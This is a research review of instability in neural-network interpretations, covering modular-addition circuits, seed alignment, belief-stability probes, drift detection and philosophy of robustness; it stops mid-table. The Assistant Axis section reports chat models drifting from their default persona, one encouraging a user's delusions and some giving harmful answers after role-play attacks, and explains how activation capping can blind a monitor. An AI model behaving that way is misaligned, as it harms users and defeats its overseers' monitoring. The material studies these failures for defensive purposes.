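*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways small networks do modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is an angle of w = 30 degrees, and a number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa).

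A "clock" network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

A "pizza" network averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

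The direction of this point is half the angle the network needs, so the network has to double it. For 1 + 1 the average lies at 30 degrees, and for 9 + 5 it lies in the opposite direction, at 210 degrees. Both sums have the answer 2, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to compute for a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, because |x| is the sum of x and −x after that replacement. Multiplying two inputs is harder for such a network.

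As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, the averaging leaves a trace in the final score, which for a pizza network is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The sums below all have the answer 2:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two points are exactly opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre and every answer scores zero. Pizza networks avoid this failure by using several circles with different step sizes. Also, no two points are exactly opposite if the count of numbers is odd.

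The table also shows that no change of coordinates, such as a rotation, can turn a clock network into a pizza network. Such a change would leave every score the same, but a clock network scores 7 + 7 and 9 + 5 equally and a pizza network doesn't. In general, if two networks give different outputs for the same input, they differ in more than their coordinates. A researcher who recorded only the final answers might miss the difference between clock and pizza networks, because both can get every sum right.

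*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks nevertheless share an algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. For example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 in both divisions. The networks do something similar with groups of neurons. In one pizza network that adds 59 numbers, a group responds to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a neuron that is strongly active for a number *n* is also active for *n* + 4 and *n* − 4. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups single out one. A clock network shows the same pattern.

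Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared algorithm explains how both types of network find the answer, but not why a pizza network gives 9 + 5 a lower score than 7 + 7 on the same circle, which matters for predicting where the network will make mistakes. Whether to average over the difference between clock and pizza networks therefore depends on what a researcher wants to predict.

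### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Researchers understand modular addition well enough to write down both procedures. For most tasks they can't, so Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models have the same interpretation without knowing what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some:

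1. Find the components of model A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them. This gives a variant of A that should still work in the same way.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn A's representations into those of its variant, and into those of model B.
3. Record whether A is at least as close to its variant as to B.
4. Do the same starting from B, and repeat everything n times.

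If s is the number of times, out of 2n, that a model was at least as close to its own variant, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0. When each is closer to its own variant only half the time, as it would be by chance, s is n and congruity is 1. Rotating one model's representations doesn't affect the result, because a linear map can undo any rotation.

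To check their congruity measure, Sun and Toneva designed six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between those that used different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted. The measure can therefore show degrees of similarity.

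Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification in pretrained models. Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with what Tigges and colleagues had found by studying the circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't yet explain why.

Sun and Toneva's theory connects this test to the problem of levels. It defines the compression of an interpretation as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. A very general description, such as "adds numbers correctly", has high compression because many dissimilar networks fit it, so similar representations are weak evidence that two such interpretations are equivalent. They also argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of detail, so their method can't replace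 the open choice that Biderman and colleagues ask for.

The first step is probably the weakest, because it requires a reliable list of the components that don't matter, and circuits often change with the sample of prompts. Altering those components may also produce variants that are much closer to the original model than a separately trained model using the same algorithm would be. The main experiments compare procedures, sizes, families and tasks, but not different seeds of one model.

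### Is the difference between seeds a rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that transformers of the same design, trained from different seeds, compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The paper tests only small models: a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters and nine seeds of Pythia-70M.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the activations of another. In most layers of Pythia-70M, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then used Procrustes alignment to find the best rotation between the seeds. After rotation, the same autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. The test uses one autoencoder for both models, so disagreement between autoencoders trained on a single model doesn't affect it.

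The rotations also looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation at all is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · trace(R)

A random rotation in many dimensions has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) close to zero. Pythia-70M has d = 512, so the expected distance is √1024 = 32, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. One would expect this if nothing in training favours a particular set of axes in the residual stream.

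The evidence that the seeds share features is weaker. On the toy model, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of the variance. Good reconstruction after a rotation may show only that the two models' activations have a similar overall spread. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation rose from close to zero before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. This is still far from the near-perfect agreement expected if the models differed only by a rotation.

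Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed. In the middle layers, features had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best match in another seed's dictionary, without any rotation. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, a feature and its true counterpart would be almost perpendicular, and even the best of 4,000 unrelated directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. The matches may be close because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the result is not evidence about the models.

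The paper recommends rotating steering directions before using them on a model trained with another seed, but its steering experiments tested only unrotated directions. On Pythia-70M, these directions changed the outputs of models trained with other seeds more than they changed the outputs of the model they came from. The experiments don't show whether rotation would have fixed this problem.

If the claim holds even approximately, averaging feature directions from different seeds without first aligning them is a mistake. Nine mutually perpendicular unit vectors have an average of length 1/3, which points in none of the original directions. Aligning the models would avoid this, but Procrustes alignment returns a best rotation for any two models, even a clock network and a pizza network. Researchers would still need to check how well the aligned models agree, both in which features are active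 and in how they behave on inputs where the two mechanisms would give different results.

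## Can instability itself be used as a measurement?

Some researchers use the amount of instability as a measurement instead of averaging it away. They disturb something, record how far a representation or an answer moves, and use that number to predict an outcome such as an error. A successful measure would predict the outcome in cases that weren't used to build it, and do so better than simpler measures.

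A correlation by itself falls short of this, as an invented set of 1,000 answers shows:

| Topic | Unstable answers | Wrong among unstable | Stable answers | Wrong among stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| Obscure | 300 | 120 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 350 | 122 (35%) | 650 | 98 (15%) |

Across all topics, unstable answers are wrong more than twice as often as stable ones, but within each topic, instability does not predict errors. Obscure topics produce both the instability and the errors, so the topic alone predicts errors better than instability does.

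### Changing what counts as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, perturb the definition of truth and leave the model alone. They use statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, each domain has statements that are neither. Some come from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others contain invented names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The method has three steps:

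1. Train a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others.
2. Relabel one group of the "neither" statements as true, and train the probe again on the same activations.
3. Apply both probes to true statements left out of training. The retraction rate is the share of those accepted by the first probe that the second one rejects.

An example with two-number activations shows how a label can flip. Suppose a simple probe assigns each statement to the class with the nearer average. True statements average (4, 0), false ones (0, 0) and unfamiliar ones (0, 4), and the groups are equally large. At first, the "not true" class contains the false and unfamiliar statements, so its average is (0, 2). After the unfamiliar statements are relabelled as "true", the "true" class averages (2, 2) and the "not true" class averages (0, 0).

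| True statement | Distance to "true" and "not true", before | Distance to "true" and "not true", after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (4, 0) | 0 and 4.5 | 2.8 and 4 | Stays true |
| Q = (2, −1) | 2.2 and 3.6 | 3 and 2.2 | Retracted |
| R = (2, 2) | 2.8 and 2 | 0 and 2.8 | Newly accepted |

The activations did not change. If the unfamiliar statements had averaged (0, 1), closer to the false ones, Q would still have been classified as true. The retraction rate therefore depends on where the relabelled statements lie in the model's activation space, which is what Dies and colleagues want to know.

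The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered 16 models. Relabelling unfamiliar statements flipped up to 40.6% of the probe's judgements, compared with at most 8.2% for familiar fiction. The current version covers 21 models, has a revised design and gives much smaller figures for the probe. The table pools its counts over all the models:

| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
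|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Unfamiliar, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Familiar fiction | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Medicine is the only domain where unfamiliar content causes clearly more retractions than fiction, and random activations cause just as many there. For cities, fiction causes more retractions than unfamiliar content.

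The current version relies more on a second experiment, which puts 100 statements of one kind in the prompt and then asks the model whether a true statement is true, false or neither. For cities, the models retracted about half of the true statements they had previously accepted when the prompt contained unfamiliar statements, and 27% when it contained fiction. For word definitions, they retracted 49% to 67% with unfamiliar statements and 34% with fiction. The effect is large, but it may not reflect beliefs about cities or words, because answering "neither" counts as a retraction and a hundred meaningless sentences could make that answer more likely for any question.

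The choice of probe also strongly affects the results. When Dies and colleagues switched to a probe based on class averages, like the one in the example, relabelling random activations produced retraction rates of 40% for cities and 79% for words. In the first version, a similar probe produced the most flips for familiar fiction, reversing the main result. They attribute these results to the probe's sensitivity, not to the models. They are probably right, but this means that a retraction rate depends on both the probe and the model.

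Some retractions may be reasonable. The true statements that models tended to retract included "A violin is a string" and others with ambiguous names or rare words. A high retraction rate could therefore help identify doubtful labels in a dataset. However, the study doesn't test whether the rate predicts a model's errors, so it hasn't yet shown how the rate is useful.

### Does an unstable belief give way under pressure?

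A September 2026 follow-up, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), does test a prediction. It starts from the philosophical idea that a stable belief survives when the believer assumes other things they haven't ruled out. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but its belief about Oslo is more fragile if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

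They use a probe to sort statements into those the model believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement on. For each believed statement P, they go through every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, and probe the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x for which support for P stays above the belief threshold) / (number of x)

If there are 1,000 other statements that the model doesn't reject, and support for P stays above the threshold with 880 of them, γ is 0.88. Across 12 models, the typical average was 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.74 for word definitions, and 0.71 for medical statements.

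Dies and colleagues measured how much a model's answer moves when a user disagrees three times in a row. To separate stability from the strength of a belief, they paired statements that the probe scored as about equally probable, then compared the more stable one with the less stable one. Matching on probability is a good baseline because probability alone explained between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability in a typical model. The model's answer moved more on the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain.

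In the median case, the probability of the first answer moved only 1 to 3 percentage points more per challenge for the less stable statement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. Movement also includes increases in confidence, so it isn't the same as giving in. The result supports a weak general tendency, but a developer couldn't use it to predict which answers will change.

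The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, even after accounting for probability. This makes pure measurement noise a less likely explanation, but all the models were tested on the same sentences with the same kind of probe, so the wording or the method could have produced the agreement. Dies and colleagues also warn against treating stability as a score to maximise. A false belief that resisted all evidence would be perfectly stable, and revising a belief for a good reason would lower a model's score.

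### Spread across repeated answers

Error detectors often disturb a model by letting it answer the same question several times, with the random choice of words supplying the variation. INSIDE, a method that Chen, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, measures the variation in the activations instead of the wording. It takes one activation for each of K answers and builds a table Σ of the dot products between them, after centring. The score is

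(1/K) · log det(Σ + αI)

where the determinant, det, is large when the activations point in many different directions, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With two answers whose centred activations have length 1 and cosine c, the determinant is (1 + α)² − c². For α = 0.001, the score is −3.1 if the activations are identical, −0.14 if c is 0.5 and about 0 if they are perpendicular. A higher score means more spread and, if the method works, a greater risk that the answer is wrong.

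A score based on the spread of a model's activations can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. If the model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, the spread is close to its minimum. For errors that do vary, the obvious alternative is to check how often the written answers agree, which requires no access to the activations. The spread score is worth the extra trouble only if it finds errors that this check misses.

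*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which a right answer has an unstable representation behind it. It varies the question instead of sampling repeated answers, using 76,766 queries about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, or about 17 for each. One of its two scores measures whether a piece of knowledge keeps its identity across these queries, and the other measures whether its relations to other pieces stay the same. The idea comes from neuroscience, where good performance doesn't necessarily imply a stable representation. Such a benchmark could be useful if it identified right answers that become wrong when the question is reworded, since an accuracy test would give them the same score as right answers that stay right.

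### Predicting steering and detecting drift

The highest correlations come from *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), which applies Shesha, Raju's own measure of geometric stability, to two practical problems. One is predicting which models respond to steering. Raju tested up to 69 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, on made-up sentences with positive or negative sentiment, on film reviews (SST-2), and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Raju computed Shesha on one half of the data and tested steering on the other.

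The table gives rank correlations with steerability. Fisher's discriminant is a standard measure of how well classes separate. The last row gives supervised Shesha's correlation after controlling for Fisher's discriminant and a second measure of separability.

| Measure | Made-up sentences | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Shesha | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
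| Procrustes | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Unsupervised Shesha | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |
| Supervised Shesha, with controls | 0.665 | 0.764 | 0.620 |

Supervised Shesha therefore adds information that the two measures of separability lack, although Procrustes did slightly better on film reviews. But it is doubtful that this information concerns stability. The unsupervised version, which compares random halves of the coordinates, does measure stability, but it predicted steering well only on the made-up sentences and hardly at all on the real ones. The supervised version correlates the distances between sentences with their labels, without perturbing anything. It is high when sentences with the same label lie close together, so it measures something close to separability.

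No model generated any text in Raju's experiment. Raju trained a probe on the embeddings, pushed the embeddings along the probe's own direction, and used the largest fall in the probe's accuracy as the outcome. In a task with two equally common classes, a strong enough push puts every sentence on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy falls to 50%. A probe that starts at 95% can then lose 45 points, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 20. The outcome therefore partly measures the probe's initial accuracy, which the controls don't include. On sentence pairs, pushing in the probe's direction lowered accuracy only 1.3 times as much as pushing in a random direction.

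Raju's second use is to detect drift, meaning changes in a model's internal geometry after an update. For this, Raju compares the distances between inputs before and after:

drift = 1 − ρ(distances before, distances after)

Across 23 pairs of models, mostly a base model and its instruction-tuned version, drift averaged 25.1% by this formula and 12.9% by CKA. Raju calls this nearly twice the sensitivity, but the two scores have different scales, so a larger number doesn't by itself show that the formula detects drift better. Raju attributes the gap partly to CKA's invariance to rotation, but this formula is also invariant, because rotating a representation doesn't change cosine distances.

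A fairer comparison is how well drift predicts a loss of accuracy. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models, the correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. With an alarm set at 5% drift, Shesha triggered before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. The lead was small, since Shesha triggered at an average noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Procrustes triggered much earlier, but it also did so in 44% of the cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 7.3% for each of the other two.

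In another test, which made small changes to models' weights, Shesha caught 90.2% of harmful changes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Shesha could still be hard to use if harmful updates are rare. If 100 of 10,000 updates were harmful, it would catch about 90 and raise about 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Raju devised both the measure and the tests, so a comparison by another group, with alarm levels fixed in advance for every method, would be more convincing.

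### Drift away from the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far chat models move from their usual role as a helpful assistant. Three models, including Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions both as the default assistant and in 275 other roles, such as editor and ghost. The axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. Projecting a later activation onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

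Here, the conversation is the perturbation. In simulated chats about code or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis. When users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature, the models moved away from it. One example is a conversation about AI consciousness, a subject on which Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe also reversed. As Qwen moved away from the assistant end, it went from answering cautiously to encouraging a user's delusions.

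Much of the movement called "drift" seems to be a response to the latest message rather than a build-up of small changes. The content of the user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, an instruction to play a criminal moved the model away from the assistant end, and practical questions then brought it back towards that end.

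To test whether the position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening exchanges in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position during the first reply correlated with the share of harmful answers that followed at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the outcome depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Distance from the default therefore indicates that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler warning, such as asking another language model to read the first reply.

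They also treat the same movement as a fault to limit. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation h alone unless its projection onto the axis v falls below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and the floor is 5, a projection of 7 stays at 7 and a projection of 3 rises to 5. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% and barely changed scores on four tests of ability. (Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports roughly 50% in its own summary.) In the conversation about consciousness, the capped model answered with suitable caution.

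Capping provides causal evidence, because changing the position on the axis changed the behaviour. This suggests that the axis is more than a by-product of something else that makes models misbehave. However, Lu and colleagues chose the settings on the same attacks and ability tests they used to report these results, and the later case studies are few. They also set the floor near the average position for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably alters many replies that have nothing wrong with them.

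Capping activations can interfere with monitoring them. If a team caps and monitors the same layer, the reading after the cap never falls below the floor, so the monitor gives no warning even if the model misbehaves for another reason. Taking the reading before the cap, or in an earlier layer, avoids part of this problem. But capping can still change the text the model produces, which affects later activations at every layer and therefore the monitor's readings. An alarm level chosen for uncapped conversations would need retesting, ideally with real users and with roles that weren't used to define the axis.

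## Must something be stable to be real?

Many arguments about unstable features and circuits assume that a finding that recurs probably reflects something real, and that one that doesn't is probably an accident. Both assumptions are older than interpretability. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what repeated findings show. In some brain areas, neurons change what they respond to while the animal's behaviour stays the same, so neuroscientists have had to ask whether a brain can rely on an unstable representation.

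### What agreement can show

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls something robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it give the same result. We believe that a table is real partly because sight and touch find its edges in the same place. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, describes the general procedure in four steps:

1. Collect several independent ways of detecting or deriving the thing.
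2. Look for what stays the same across all of them.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any cases in which the agreement fails.

Physicists estimated Avogadro's number, which relates the mass of a substance to its number of molecules, using the jiggling of small particles in a liquid, radioactive decay, X-rays and electrochemistry, and got similar values. These methods rely on such different assumptions that they were very unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount, so their agreement was strong evidence that molecules exist.

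How strongly agreement between methods supports a structure being real depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of three methods wrongly reports a structure in 10% of the samples that lack it. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those samples. But if half of each method's errors come from a chemical treatment that all three use, the treatment causes all three to be wrong together in 5% of those samples. They then agree on a false structure about 50 times as often, even though each method is as accurate as before.

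Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology. Many mathematical models implied that natural selection between groups, rather than individuals, rarely matters. Then Michael Wade found a strong effect of group selection in experiments with flour beetles, and examined the models to find out why they implied otherwise. The twelve models he surveyed each made at least three of the same five assumptions, all of which were unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection.

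Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, adds a case from microscopy. Several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope showed a structure called the mesosome, which biologists now consider an artefact. Other philosophers dispute whether the evidence for mesosomes was ever robust, but the general point that methods with a shared error can produce the same false result doesn't depend on this case.

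By this standard, two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds are hardly independent methods. They have the same design and training objective and learn from the same activations. Some even share their starting directions, as the archetypal autoencoders did. Agreement between them may come from this shared procedure. Agreement on the same direction between an autoencoder, a probe trained on human labels and an intervention on the model would be better evidence, although all three still rely on the assumption that the model encodes the property as a direction. Adding an automatic description of the feature would strengthen the case only slightly, since such descriptions can sound plausible even for a model with random weights.

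### When methods disagree

Stegenga's main objection is that independent methods seldom agree. Sometimes they produce contradictory answers to the same question. In other cases, their results are so different in kind that comparing them requires further assumptions.

Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians mostly thought it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and staff seldom caught it without close contact with a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some of the animal experiments, and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive filtration masks, but had no agreed method for combining a clinician's experience with a model of sneeze droplets. British guidelines cited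 the "balance of evidence" with no account of how anyone had weighed it.

Interpretability has the same problem when a probe decodes a fact accurately but steering along the probe's direction leaves the answer unchanged. Whether these results support or undermine the claim that "the model represents this fact here" depends on what the researcher means by "represents".

Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" when methods disagree, because using several methods created the difficulty. This seems too pessimistic. Wimsatt's fourth step is to explain failures of agreement, and a mismatch between two instruments pointed at the same object can reveal the biases of both. When Méloux and colleagues compared approximate scores for circuit connections with exact ones, the differences showed where the approximation went wrong. But this worked because one method was known to be exact. Stegenga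 is right that without such a reference, we can't tell from disagreement alone which result to believe.

Stegenga also points out that a hypothesis can be true even if the evidence for it isn't robust. Agreement between independent methods may be enough to make something probable, but it isn't necessary.

### A moon that averaging removed

Wimsatt describes a real object that failed a test of stability. To sharpen satellite pictures of Mars, scientists combined many images, which averaged out random noise and made the planet's fixed features clearer. The procedure also removed Deimos, one of Mars's two moons, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to find it, for example by programming it to follow the moon's orbit.

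Deimos's position in the image is unstable, but its orbit is very stable. The averaging failed because it tested for a fixed position. Something similar could happen with a model. If a representation of factuality changes regularly with the role the model is playing, as Lampinen and colleagues suspect, then averaging over many roles could make it vanish. A researcher who plotted it against the role would see a clear pattern.

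This suggests a weaker principle than "the unstable is unreal". A result that varies should be treated as a discovery only if something about the variation is repeatable. That could be a rule relating the result to the context, or just the proportion of training runs that give each outcome. If nothing can be repeated, the result might still have been real, but we can't distinguish it from an accident.

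### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish phenomena, which repeat, from data. Lead melts at about 327 °C, but repeated measurements of the same sample give slightly different readings, even with a good thermometer. These readings are the data from which scientists infer the melting point. The melting point is a phenomenon that they infer rather than observe, and it need not match any single reading.

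The inference assumes that the readings differ because of many small, independent causes that add together and push the reading up as often as down. If so, the readings roughly follow a bell curve and their average is a good estimate of the melting point. Scientists report that estimate with a standard error, as in 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but not why the fourth reading was 327.6 °C, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed the melting.

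On this view, one dictionary or one circuit is like a single thermometer reading, and researchers who report a single circuit as "the circuit for" a task are treating a reading as the melting point. A theory of language models shouldn't be expected to explain why feature 9,041 of a particular run points where it does, but it might explain why about half of the features recur in nearly every run, or why features in a shared plane don't.

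The analogy has a limit, because averaging is right for lead only under the assumptions about its errors. If the readings clustered around two temperatures, their average would describe neither, and it would be sensible to conclude that the sample contained two substances or that the equipment was faulty. Woodward (1989) notes that scientists worry most about mistaking an artefact of their instruments for a real effect when they make claims about phenomena. Woodward also describes a phenomenon as a "relatively stable and invariant pattern" that isn't produced by the instruments or the local environment. This definition requires the pattern to be stable, but not the individual data points.

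### One series, two kinds of noise

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objects that the data can't tell a scientist which pattern is the phenomenon. Any series of measurements F(x) is the sum of a simple pattern and a remainder R(x). For a regular cycle, this is

F(x) = (a sin ωx + b cos ωx) + R(x)

One can choose any cycle length, or any other kind of pattern, and count the remaining difference as R. Every data set therefore contains infinitely many patterns, each with its own level of noise. At one extreme, a pattern with no noise merely repeats the data.

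In an invented example, a greenhouse thermometer is read at noon and midnight for four days. The first split takes each day's average as the pattern. The second uses the average of all the noon readings and the average of all the midnight readings.

| Reading | Temperature | Pattern 1: warming | Remainder | Pattern 2: daily cycle | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, noon | 14 | 10 | +4 | 15.5 | −1.5 |
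| Day 1, midnight | 6 | 10 | −4 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Day 2, noon | 15 | 11 | +4 | 15.5 | −0.5 |
| Day 2, midnight | 7 | 11 | −4 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Day 3, noon | 16 | 12 | +4 | 15.5 | +0.5 |
| Day 3, midnight | 8 | 12 | −4 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Day 4, noon | 17 | 13 | +4 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| Day 4, midnight | 9 | 13 | −4 | 7.5 | +1.5 |

Both splits add up to the same readings. The warming accounts for 7% of the variance. It is the pattern in the first split, where the other 93% is noise, and it is the noise in the second. A gardener who suspects a faulty heater wants the first split, and someone studying sunlight wants the second. McAllister concludes that each investigator decides how much noise to accept, and therefore which patterns count as phenomena. One scientist may study lead's nearly constant melting point while another studies how it changes with air pressure. Similarly, someone who wants to know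 what all training runs have in common treats the details of each seed as noise, but someone explaining one particular model has to account for them.

McAllister goes further and argues that all the patterns in a data set have an equal claim to be phenomena. A third pattern in the greenhouse data makes this harder to accept. Suppose someone proposes a 36-hour cycle, which repeats every three readings. Fitted to the eight readings, it accounts for 5.9% of the variance, almost as much as the warming, which accounts for 7.2%. Suppose the next two days then bring readings of 18, 10, 19 and 11. If we refit both patterns to all twelve readings, the warming accounts for 15.4% of the variance and the 36-hour cycle for only 0.9%.

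McAllister objects that the longer series also contains infinitely many patterns, so requiring stability can never reduce the number to a few. This is true, but a researcher usually has a specific pattern in mind, and new data can count heavily against it, as they did against the 36-hour cycle.

*Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) restates the distinction and defends it against several critics. An important part of the defence is that scientists never infer a phenomenon from the shape of the data alone. They also need empirical assumptions about what produced the data, such as those about the errors in the lead measurements, which they can test separately. In the greenhouse, the gardener could run such a test by covering the glass. If the daily cycle disappeared and the warming continued, the two patterns would have different causes, regardless of which one the gardener called noise.

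McAllister anticipated an appeal to causes and considered it circular, because one would need to know which phenomena exist before saying which patterns they cause. Covering the glass seems to avoid this circularity because, although it requires a guess about the sun, the guess can turn out to be wrong. McAllister is right that "noise" is relative to a question, and this matters for interpretability, where people often use the word as if it described the data. But it doesn't follow that investigators also choose the answer.

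Several statistical techniques score patterns by how well they balance simplicity against fit, and one might use these scores to pick the best pattern. In a later paper, *Model Selection and the Multiplicity of Patterns in Empirical Data*, McAllister argues that these techniques are designed to choose a single model, whereas many data sets are evidence for several phenomena at once. In the greenhouse data, for example, the warming and the daily cycle can both be real.

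### The stability principle

Statisticians have turned a similar idea into a working rule. In *Veridical Data Science* (2020), Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier propose that every data analysis should meet standards of predictability, computability and stability. Under the stability principle, a conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data, the method and the analyst's judgement calls, such as how to clean the data. Ordinary standard errors cover only changes to the data, because they describe how much a result would vary if the same analysis were run on other samples.

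Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes are "reasonable". Yu and Kumbier expect analysts to write down which changes they consider appropriate and why. For example, an analyst might specify that a claim about the circuit for recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia covers any phrasing of the question. If the circuit changes when the question is paraphrased, that is evidence against this claim, but not against a claim about only one sentence template.

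Yu and Kumbier use predictability as a check on stability. They first discard models that predict poorly on held-out data, then examine how much the results vary among the rest. Discarding the poor models guards against a procedure that returns the same wrong answer every time, and keeps a bad model from making a good result look unstable. But the principle concerns what an analyst is entitled to report, and something that fails the test may still be real.

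### Neurons that change while behaviour doesn't

Neuroscience has the best-studied case of an unstable representation in a system that works. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a T-shaped virtual maze, where a visual cue told them whether to turn left or right. Over several weeks, they recorded hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation. On any given day, different neurons were active at different places, and together they covered the whole maze. But among the neurons strongly tuned to a place, 60% changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. The mice had already learned the task, and their performance stayed about the same. Neuroscientists call such changes representational drift.

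A brain could tolerate drift if other areas read out a combination of neurons that stays constant. Suppose two neurons have activities of (3, 1) at one place in the maze on Monday and (1, 3) there on Friday. A read-out that adds them gives 4 on both days. A read-out that uses only the first neuron, multiplied by 4/3, also gives 4 on Monday but only 1.3 on Friday. Someone with only Monday's data couldn't tell which read-out would still work on Friday.

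Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, looked for lasting read-outs in the recordings from the maze. They estimated the mouse's position, speed and direction of view as weighted sums of the neurons' activities, which is how a linear probe works. With weights fitted separately for each day, the average error for position was about 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm for chance. They then tested how well fixed weights worked:

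| Read-out | Result |
|---|---|
| Fitted on one day and used on others | Less accurate the further apart the days |
| One set of weights fitted to many days | Slightly but significantly worse than daily weights |
| Weights allowed to change by about 12–25% per session | About as good as daily weights |

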